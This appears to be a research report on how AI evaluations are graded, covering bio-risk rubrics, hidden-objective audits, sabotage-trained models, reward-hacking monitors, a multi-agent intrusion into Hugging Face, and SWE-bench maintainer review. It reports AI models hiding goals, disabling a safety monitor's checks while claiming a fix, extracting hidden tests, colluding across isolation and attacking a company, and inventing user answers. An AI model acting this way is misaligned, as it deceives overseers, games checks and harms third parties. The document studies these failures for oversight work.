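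Transcripts from the laboratory trial suggest that the gap arose partly because the models often recommended the wrong materials for the DNA assembly task. People with models submitted their first requests for supplies sooner than the other group but were no more likely to request the right ones. An expert might have noticed the errors, but a novice has little knowledge to check them against. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

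Expert judgement of how useful a model would be in the laboratory was also unreliable, at least in this case. Before the trial, subject specialists and skilled forecasters overestimated how well both groups would do. They predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core sequence, so they expected models to more than double the success rate.

None of this shows that current models are safe. The trial used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. The trial also tested only novices, and a trained biologist, who could recognise and correct a model's mistakes, might gain more from the same answers.

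### Whether expert rubrics solve the problem

Experts don't have to read every answer. They can write a rubric describing what a dangerous answer would contain, and a model grader can apply it thousands of times. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives an example in which two people with doctorates in microbiology write the rubric and the research team refines it by reviewing the automated grader's test results. Under the standard, developers should also state the qualifications of any human graders, because people without enough subject knowledge may be unsuitable.

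There is good evidence that structure helps automatic graders. In Mu's study, graders that broke the judgement into parts did better than those that gave one overall verdict, even though both used the same underlying model. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, finds that a task-specific rubric improves agreement between automatic and human graders more than anything else.

How well automated grading works depends on the rubric's criteria. For *HelpBench* (2026), researchers wrote rubrics for advice on privacy, safety and security. The automated grader's scores correlated with the researchers' own at 0.96 on factual points, but only 0.78 on how well the answer delivered the advice. These figures may somewhat overstate the agreement, because the team kept rewording the delivery criteria until the correlation stopped improving. Similarly, Deng, Farber and Tang (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned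 LLM Grading*, found that their grader of short science answers agreed well with experts on yes-or-no decisions but less well as the rubric made finer distinctions.

Severity is one of those finer distinctions. A model can easily check whether an answer names a particular component. Scale AI's graders instead judge how much closer the answer brings a beginner to succeeding, and the laboratory trial suggests that even specialists judge this badly.

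A rubric also needs a reliable source of subject knowledge. StrongREJECT, whose rubric contains none, accepted nearly all of the deliberately wrong answers. Liu and colleagues' grader compares each answer with a reference that lists what a correct one should include, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and fairly weak model, generated the references. The grader may therefore mark a correct answer as incorrect because it differs from GPT-3.5 Turbo's reference. Web searches are not an easy substitute for an expert either, since they barely changed the plain grader's results in Wu and colleagues' test.

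Even a rubric written by a good expert covers only the routes to harm that the expert thought of. If a model proposes an unfamiliar method, its answer may match none of the listed items and receive a low score, and this is more likely the more inventive the answer is. Padmakumar and colleagues' programs similarly overlooked violations that took an unexpected form. An expert who reads the answer directly has a chance of recognising a method that wasn't on the list.

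A fair test of the reply would have one group of specialists write the rubrics and another group judge a sample of answers without seeing the grader's scores. The sample would have to include answers the grader had passed as harmless, because any failures it missed would be among them. Outsiders probably couldn't repeat the test for the most dangerous subjects, since a rubric detailed enough for someone to recognise a working method would also be a partial guide to it.

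## Finding behaviour nobody specified: a hidden objective and cheating in agent runs

A rubric, a test suite or a list of harmful requests specifies what a grader should look for, but some failures are found only if someone notices something odd and works out what it means. For example, a model may have acquired an aim its developers don't know about, or an agent may get a perfect score by a method the task's author never considered.

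### Auditing games

To test whether auditors can discover a model's hidden objective, researchers need a model whose objective they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues proposed a game in which one team trains a model to have a particular fault, and auditors who don't know what the fault is try to find it. The model in their game had a hidden objective and had learned to keep it secret.

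Anthropic gave this game to teams of human researchers and later to AI agents. Its July 2025 paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains why human results are hard to build on. A person who has learned the answer can't play again, auditors differ in skill, and recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. A handful of human teams therefore can't provide a reliable success rate to compare with the agents'.

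Anthropic's investigator agent could chat with the target model, search its training data and use tools that inspect its internal workings. A single run found the hidden goal 13% of the time. The agent tended to settle on an early hypothesis, much as an automated attacker can settle on one kind of attack. But an agent can start afresh as often as needed, and when Anthropic ran many in parallel and had an outer program combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

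If the runs were independent, the chance that at least one found the goal would be 43% for four runs (1 − 0.87^4) and 75% for ten. If the pooled system combined more than four runs, its 42% success rate was below that chance. One likely reason is that the system also has to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones. The 42% may still overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic had used the same game while developing it.

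*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and each trained not to confess. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and it ended each investigation with 10 guesses. A run counted as a success if a model grader judged that any of the 10 described the real behaviour, which is a generous standard.

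With only an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding another technique, such as asking the target to continue raw text, barely changed this. But when a second model wrote a varied set of texts, ran them all on the target and returned the results, the success rate rose to 58%. The technique was the same, so the agent seems to have failed to vary its texts or keep trying. The gain was large for models that had learned the hidden behaviour from documents describing it, but mostly disappeared for models that had learned it from demonstrations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

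Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and sometimes it couldn't separate the relevant results from the noise. In other cases it had the relevant evidence but didn't form a hypothesis from it.

One of the tools was Petri, an automated auditor that expands short written instructions into long test conversations. With summaries of these conversations, the agent identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone. Petri's standard instructions focus on high-stakes sabotage. An automated auditor can therefore search for behaviour nobody specified and still depend heavily on the situations people thought to write down.

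AuditBench compares tools for one agent, but it does not show what a person would have done with the same evidence. A smaller experiment at Anthropic answers that question more directly.

### The same transcripts, read by an agent and a person

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had information about Anthropic's internal systems. They trained three copies to sabotage the company's work, one on examples of blatant sabotage and two on examples meant to be subtle, although some of these were obvious too. They also used two benign models, the original version and one trained on documents about Claude's intended values.

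Anthropic's version of Petri then ran about 2,100 test conversations with the models, starting from about 700 written instructions. It scored each conversation for various kinds of bad behaviour, averaged the scores and wrote a summary report on each model. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

On its own, the agent exposed only the blatant saboteur. The summary reports did not describe the other two as saboteurs, and those two scored no worse on average than the benign models. Bowman identified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

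Petri had already produced the incriminating conversations and had nearly always scored and summarised each one correctly, so Bowman didn't have better evidence than the agent. In one conversation, the blatant saboteur had to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing. It rewrote the monitor's checks to return nothing and reported that the problem was solved. In another, a different saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

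The agent lost this evidence when it combined the conversations. Suppose 20 conversations out of 2,100 score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2. The overall average is then 2.08, almost the same as the 2 it would be without those 20. Bowman instead read the conversations with the highest scores. He found many of the worst examples among those that scored highly for bizarre behaviour, which was not a measure of sabotage.

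A program could sort by the highest score, but the judgement Bowman made afterwards is harder to automate. The original internal version of Sonnet 4.5, a benign model, had also given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Bowman looked for more evidence of sabotage, couldn't find any, and kept his estimate below 50%. Treutlein and colleagues didn't test whether a model could have weighed these cases as well as he did.

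It was also one game with one auditor. Someone guessing at random would label all five models correctly once in 32 tries, or once in 10 if they knew that three were saboteurs. Bowman's high confidence and the examples he found make luck unlikely, but they don't show how often another auditor would succeed. He missed some incriminating material. For example, one saboteur wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities when prompted to continue a sentence about its next deployment.

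The test was harder than a real audit because all five models, including the benign ones, behaved erratically more often than the released Sonnet 4.5. Compared with the released version, the saboteurs' averages would have stood out, and the agent would have caught all three on its own. But the test was also easier in one way, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. A model that only made its work slightly worse might never produce an incriminating conversation, and auditors would have to compare its average performance across many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't seen their automated agents do this effectively.

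Unrealistic test conversations are another problem, and they affect both people and agents if both rely on the same conversations. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how easy it was to distinguish Petri's test conversations from real use. In tests for reward hacking, Petri's conversations were judged more realistic than real ones only 4.6% of the time. Giving Petri real system prompts, tools and code raised this to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly, so the artificial setting doesn't seem to have distorted that result. It could still matter for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

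### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating by an agent can be hard to find because the automated scorer records it as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent group that tests AI agents, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted intermediate work containing an exploit that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs:

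| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

An evaluator who trusted the scorer would have reported a time horizon about 24 times as long as the one METR's usual method gives. If reviewers catch only some of the cheating, the result will fall between the two, and readers can't tell how far off it is.

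Even if evaluators detected every case of cheating, they still wouldn't know the model's true ability. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can make the estimate too low. Excluding such runs left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

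METR's post doesn't explain how people and models divided the work of detecting the cheating, but the earlier *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) describes how METR looked for reward hacking that year. Staff checked runs with unusual scores, searched transcripts for words such as "hack" and "exploit", and used models to classify some transcripts. A person then reviewed every run before METR labelled it as reward hacking.

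This method can confirm a suspicion, but it doesn't show how much cheating nobody suspected. MALT contains 8,229 runs that METR presumed to be harmless and didn't review by hand. From a reviewed sample, METR estimated that about 6% of these labels were wrong. That would be roughly 490 runs with problematic behaviour that the searches missed, although many of the problems may have been minor. By comparison, the dataset has 103 confirmed examples of unprompted reward hacking.

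### Testing model monitors against human labels

METR built MALT to check whether models could do more of this work. Contractors and staff reviewed 2,690 transcripts, and METR then asked model monitors to classify them. The best monitors caught 80–90% of the runs with bad behaviour while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones.

How useful such a monitor is depends on how common cheating is. If 50 out of 1,000 runs involved cheating, a monitor with these error rates would flag 40 to 45 of them, along with about 48 honest runs. A person would read about 90 transcripts instead of 1,000, but about half would be false alarms, and the monitor would miss 5 to 10 cheating runs. METR likewise concludes that the monitors are useful if someone has time to review the false alarms.

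Most of MALT's bad examples were also easier to detect than real ones. METR had instructed a model to misbehave in 1,505 runs, and its attempts were often obvious. Seeing the model's written reasoning helped little in detecting reward hacking, because the cheating was visible in the code. It helped much more in detecting deliberate underperformance, where the final work may look like an honest failure.

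More recent results suggest that long agent runs remain difficult. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined examples of reward hacking from 11 public datasets and tested six models as monitors on about 5,000 of them. The best monitor had an AUROC of 0.962, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen hack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless answer.

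That figure combines results from very different material. On MALT and TRACE, the two collections of multi-step agent runs with human-reviewed labels, the four strongest monitors that completed the whole test were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate than on the other sources, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues point out that the sources differ in several ways, so the number of steps may not be the cause. All six monitors were fairly cheap models, and a frontier model might do better. But the test also left out every transcript longer than 32,000 tokens, and real agent runs can be far longer.

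Human and automated labels can also differ over what counts as cheating. For *HACKTRACE* (2026), a study of reward hacking in code generation, a person reviewed 305 runs without seeing a model judge's labels and disagreed with the judge on only nine. In two of these, the judge had wrongly flagged a program that always gave the same output, even though that output was correct for every input. Five others involved changes to a test file that the judge labelled a shortcut and the person did not, and the last two were borderline. Most of the disagreements were therefore about what counts as a shortcut. More accurate monitoring wouldn't resolve them, because someone has to decide which changes the task allows.

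People can make this decision after reading a few runs, then have a model apply it to thousands. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, researchers read individual sessions from real coding work and chose to count how often agents claimed more success than the evidence supported and how often they weakened tests or review without permission. Claude Fable drafted detailed rubrics, which the researchers revised by hand after checking its verdicts. Claude Opus 5 then judged 8,600 sessions and found severe cases of each behaviour in about 2% of the public sessions.

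One session shows why the first step matters. An agent had to interview a user about a software design, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each one, saved them in a file for other agents to follow, and gave the user a summary. The user asked where the answers had come from, since nobody had asked them any questions. A grader that checked only whether the file existed and listed clear decisions would have found nothing wrong.

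The researchers concentrated on avoiding false alarms among the severe cases. They reviewed what the judge had flagged and had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against each severe verdict. They also compared the judge's verdicts with a small set of sessions they had labelled by hand, but this is a much weaker check for missed cases. The 2% figures may therefore be too low, and they don't cover types of misbehaviour the researchers hadn't noticed in their own reading.

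### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they attack software through a specified weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages, worked together to look for ways to fool the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

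Roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Reading the messages alone at ten seconds each would have taken about 175 hours, or nearly all of three people's time over six ten-hour days. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

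The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large groups of other agents. The agents searched the transcripts and messages for patterns, sorted them into categories and picked out a few passages for people to read. The investigators spot-checked the results, changed the agents' instructions when the answers were poor, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

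One of the investigators' most useful checks was for missing data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for known signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen were about the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much broader set, which let the investigators account for well over 95% of the messages.

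Searching the original 285 transcripts more thoroughly could not have filled this gap, because OpenAI had selected them by looking for things it already knew about. The random sample showed how much that selection had left out.

The agents doing the analysis also made mistakes that took people some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they didn't test this. They also misunderstood "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages. Until the third visit, they thought it referred to a stage of a project, but it was part of an agent's name.

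The investigators were more worried about errors of judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. The agent analysing the transcript didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When they asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because other agents had approved the change.

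A second opinion from another copy of the same model gave the investigators little protection. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models identified in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no specific evidence that it had deliberately misled them, but they couldn't rule it out. They say an investigation of this size would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, so they could either rely on an analysis they could only partly check or read a tiny fraction of the material themselves.

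## Code that passes the tests: review by maintainers and audits of benchmarks

An agent can write code that is wrong or badly written and still pass the tests without cheating, because tests check only what their authors thought of. Correct solutions can also fail, usually because the tests require a detail that the task never mentioned. Software is a good field for measuring both errors because open-source projects already have maintainers, experts who decide which changes are good enough to accept.

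Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks taken from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives an agent a real report of a bug or missing feature and the project's code from just before the fix. The agent writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code, and two groups of hidden tests are run on the result. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass if the patch solves the problem, while the second group checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. In a real project, the patch would arrive as a pull request, and a maintainer would either merge it or ask for changes.

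### METR's review by four maintainers

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared these tests with the judgement of the projects' maintainers. METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (which generates documentation) and pytest (which runs tests). They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed.

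The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers saw many tasks several times, with patches from different models, but this doesn't seem to have made them harsher or more lenient.

The AI patches benefited because METR removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers not to object if a patch came without new tests. Other conditions were less realistic. The issues were old, and the maintainers couldn't use continuous integration, the automatic checks that normally run on every pull request. Instead, METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. The maintainers may also have guessed who wrote some patches, since AI code often has a recognisable style.

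### Correcting for inconsistent reviewers

Maintainers, like lawyers and clinicians who judge professional answers, can be inconsistent or particular, so their rejection of a patch doesn't prove that it is bad. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged for the same tasks. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

Most of the rejected human patches were probably close to acceptable, so the disagreement seems to be mostly about finishing touches. The maintainers also rated each patch's progress towards being mergeable. The human patches averaged about 90%, and around 85% of them scored at least 80%.

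METR treated 68% as a perfect score and divided every acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score would be 34 / 68 = 50%. The same adjustment leaves the test scores unchanged, because all of the human patches passed the tests.

Dividing by 68% assumes that the maintainers never accepted a bad patch. More generally,

share accepted = 0.68 × m + f × (1 − m),

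where m is the share of patches that deserve to be merged and f is the chance that a maintainer accepts one that doesn't. METR's published averages imply that the maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. If f is zero, about 55% of those patches deserved to be merged. If the maintainers also accepted one bad patch in ten, the figure drops to about 47%.

The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. A standard 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the share of passing AI patches that deserved merging between 47% and 69%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The 68% may also be too high if maintainers recognised some of the human patches from their own projects, which would make the estimated share for AI patches somewhat too low.

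### The gap between tests and maintainers

After a correction for inconsistent reviewing, the models' scores from maintainers averaged 24.2 percentage points lower than their scores from the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that, even with the correction, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest and Sphinx each had only one reviewer, so the differences may reflect the reviewers as much as the projects.

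METR also converted the results into time horizons, using estimates of how long each task would take a person:

| Model | Patches that passed, of 95 tasks | Time horizon, tests | Time horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
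| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These figures are rough. Most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length, so METR had to extrapolate to find the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. METR trusts the finding that tests greatly overstate the time horizon, but not the trend from one model to the next.

The evidence that maintainers' scores are also rising more slowly than test scores is weak. The difference was 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5), which isn't significant at the 5% level. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, maintainers' scores rose faster.

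The blog Entropic Thoughts found that a flat line fitted METR's merge rates better than a rising one and concluded that language models hadn't improved at programming for over a year, but five models are far too few to support that. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that METR's Joel Becker has pointed out that capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap would close quickly. At that rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5's maintainer time horizon would grow from 8 minutes to 50 in about 8 to 16 months. This assumes that the quality maintainers care about improves as fast as test scores do, which METR's data can't establish.

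### Which rejections a better test could have prevented

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection, choosing "core functionality" if the patch had a bug or didn't solve the problem. A better test could in principle catch every such fault, because the code must do the wrong thing on some input. The Decoder reports that METR put a meaningful share of the rejections in this category, so the rejections weren't only a matter of taste.

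Other patches solved the problem but broke something else. A project's full set of automatic checks would probably catch many of these. The rest had poor code quality, with faults such as excessive length or ignoring the project's conventions. Formatting programs can detect some of these faults, but a test that only runs the code can't show whether it is needlessly hard to read.

Over time, the problems in the Anthropic models' patches shifted towards poor code quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers found more functional faults among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests had only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as the two newer Claude models, but maintainers judged its code to be much worse.

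*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used language models to write extra tests for SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. The new tests rejected 264 of 484 wrong patches (55%) that had passed the original tests. The researchers couldn't add tests for 81 tasks, usually because the official patch was the only correct one among those that passed. Without a second correct patch, they couldn't check whether a new test required details specific to the official one.

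Maintainers' other demands can sometimes become tests too. *SWE-Gate* (2026) wrote tests for requests that maintainers had made during code review, such as keeping a change compatible with existing code. Many patches that worked correctly still failed these tests. However, a maintainer had to notice and raise each problem before the researchers could write a test for it.

### Maintainers' standards written down in advance

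METR's maintainers didn't review any models released after Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the blind review with 2026 models. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers created 150 tasks from their own projects and wrote down what they would require before merging a solution. They spent over 40 hours on each task.

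Programs and model graders then apply the maintainers' criteria. Some criteria are ordinary tests of behaviour. Others limit which files a patch may change or require that any tests the agent wrote fail on the original, broken code, since a test that passes before the fix doesn't test the fix. A language model can adapt the hidden tests to the names the agent chose, so that correct solutions aren't rejected over naming. Each author also checked the criteria by trying to pass them with deliberately bad code and to fail them with a valid alternative solution.

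In one task, an agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a multi-line warning but sent the rest directly to the same output. Users would see the same text, so a test of the output would pass. The maintainer had made this a reason to reject the patch, because if someone later changed where the function sends its output, only the first line of the warning would go to the new place.

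Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest of the models Cognition tested, with 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. A patch scores zero if it breaks any essential requirement. Otherwise it earns a weighted score that includes less important matters such as style. These scores can't be compared directly with METR's adjusted acceptance rates, and Cognition chose difficult tasks. Lu and colleagues don't report whether maintainers would agree with the verdicts if they read the graded patches without seeing the scores. The results suggest that models released in 2026 still often fell short of maintainers' standards, but they don't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed.

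### What changes when agents get feedback

METR gave each model one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. The study therefore measures how often an agent's first submission is good enough, and METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a finding by Watanabe and colleagues that projects merged most pull requests from the coding agent Claude Code, but that people had to revise nearly half of those first. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) gives a lower figure. The researchers read 717 pull requests from coding agents, and 15.4% of the merged ones had needed explicit involvement from a reviewer. They also found that some rejections had more to do with a project's workflow than with the agent's work.

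Merge rates from real projects therefore can't replace METR's experiment. A merged patch may be good because someone corrected it, and a rejected patch may have been fine. Blind review avoids some of these complications, but it also removes the feedback.

METR raises the possibility that maintainers' standards may also change, because agents now write and review more code. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Three in four maintainers said they used AI tools to help vet submissions, mostly to summarise changes or look for logical errors. As vetting with AI becomes more common, maintainers' decisions will be a less independent check on AI code.

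### Models as code reviewers

If models could recognise the patches that maintainers would reject, most of METR's gap could be closed cheaply. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three recent Claude models as reviewers. They collected 90 AI-written patches for Django, a web framework, all of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Stronger tests, followed by a recheck of every label, divided them into 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones. Each model could read the project's code and run its own tests before deciding. At the "high" effort setting, the results were:

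| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | 12 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 35 (9%) | 4.7 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 (11%) | 0.8 cents |

At lower effort settings, the models accepted up to 78% of the wrong patches. Even so, their reviews would be worth paying a few cents for. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, a project that merges everything ends up with 83% of its merged patches correct, and one that merges only the patches Opus accepts at high effort ends up with 91%.

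The missed failures may be less serious than they look, because the stronger tests come from the official fix, which sometimes does more than the bug report asked for. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the 55 wrong patches against the reports and judged that 32 had failed a test of behaviour that the report didn't require. It found only six for which the report clearly required the behaviour, and Opus at high effort had accepted one of those. Across all models and settings, in 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer had named the defect but decided that it didn't matter.

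A maintainer would know whether it matters, but Shen and colleagues didn't involve any maintainers, and a single model judged what each report required, with no human check. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that builds an AI review tool, although their results aren't favourable to such tools.

*MathlibPR* (2026) asked models whether proposed changes to a library of computer-checked mathematics were ready to merge, and compared their answers with maintainers' real decisions. The models almost never identified the unready changes, even when they could inspect the library with coding tools. At the hardest stage, every change already built without errors, so running the code wouldn't have revealed much. The best model without tools had a balanced accuracy of 36.0%, which is the average of its accuracy on ready changes and its accuracy on unready ones. Guessing between the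 two would score 50%, but models could also answer that they were uncertain, which presumably lowered their scores.

### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified was meant to have few faulty tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three independently checking each task, and kept 500 that seemed fair. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many of those 500 tasks were faulty.

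OpenAI started with 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of 138:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% | 49 |
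| Tests check for features the task didn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

One task asked agents to add support for reading Python's type hints to a program that draws code diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so an agent could solve the problem completely and still fail because it had chosen another name. In another case, a developer had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function at once, but the task described only one of them. Agents often fixed that bug and failed the tests for the other two.

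The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the full benchmark. The true share may be higher, because the engineers didn't review the other 362 tasks. The tests for those tasks are less likely to reject correct code, since o3 passed them consistently, but they could still accept wrong code.

If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because it had memorized the real fixes from its training data. On one Django task, the tests required an `edit_only` option that the task hadn't mentioned. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the option from Django's release notes.

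OpenAI used automated red-teaming to see how widely models remembered the benchmark's tasks. GPT-5 had 15 turns with each of three models to draw out what they remembered of each task, while another model judged how much they revealed. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some fixes, in some cases word for word. A test that requires a name the task doesn't mention therefore favors models that have seen the answer, as well as adding noise.

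Memorization may also mislead models when they review patches. At medium effort, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 64% of the wrong patches for tasks whose official fix it could reproduce in full, compared with 27% for other tasks. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may have compared patches with the memorized fix and missed small differences. However, the memorized tasks could also have been harder to review.

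### Why METR found only one such case

METR also looked for correct patches that the tests had rejected. The maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 tasks and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task (3.7%). OpenAI's much higher figure of 59.4% measures something different.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, and METR says it didn't pick them at random. The sample is also small, so even if it had been random, finding one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

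The standards also differed: OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers asked whether they would merge a particular patch. If a patch failed the tests because of a function name the task didn't mention, but also contained a bug or was badly written, METR wouldn't count it as wrongly rejected.

A rough calculation shows that both findings could be true. If 16% of METR's 95 tasks had faulty tests that no model could pass, those tasks would account for a little over a third of all the failing patches, or about 10 of the 27 tasks. If half of those patches solved the problem and maintainers would merge 40% of that half, METR should have found about two wrongly rejected patches. It found one, which is well within the range of chance.

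The number matters for METR's main result because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR repeated its analysis with the 3.7% rate and got similar results. If maintainers would have merged 10% of the failing patches, the 24-point gap would shrink to about 18 points. Correcting for faulty tests could therefore reduce the gap but is unlikely to remove it.

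### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. In July 2026, it withdrew that advice after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Frontier models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

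This time, models did much more of the searching. An automated filter first checked the instructions, tests and earlier attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then had agents and engineers examine the flagged tasks separately.

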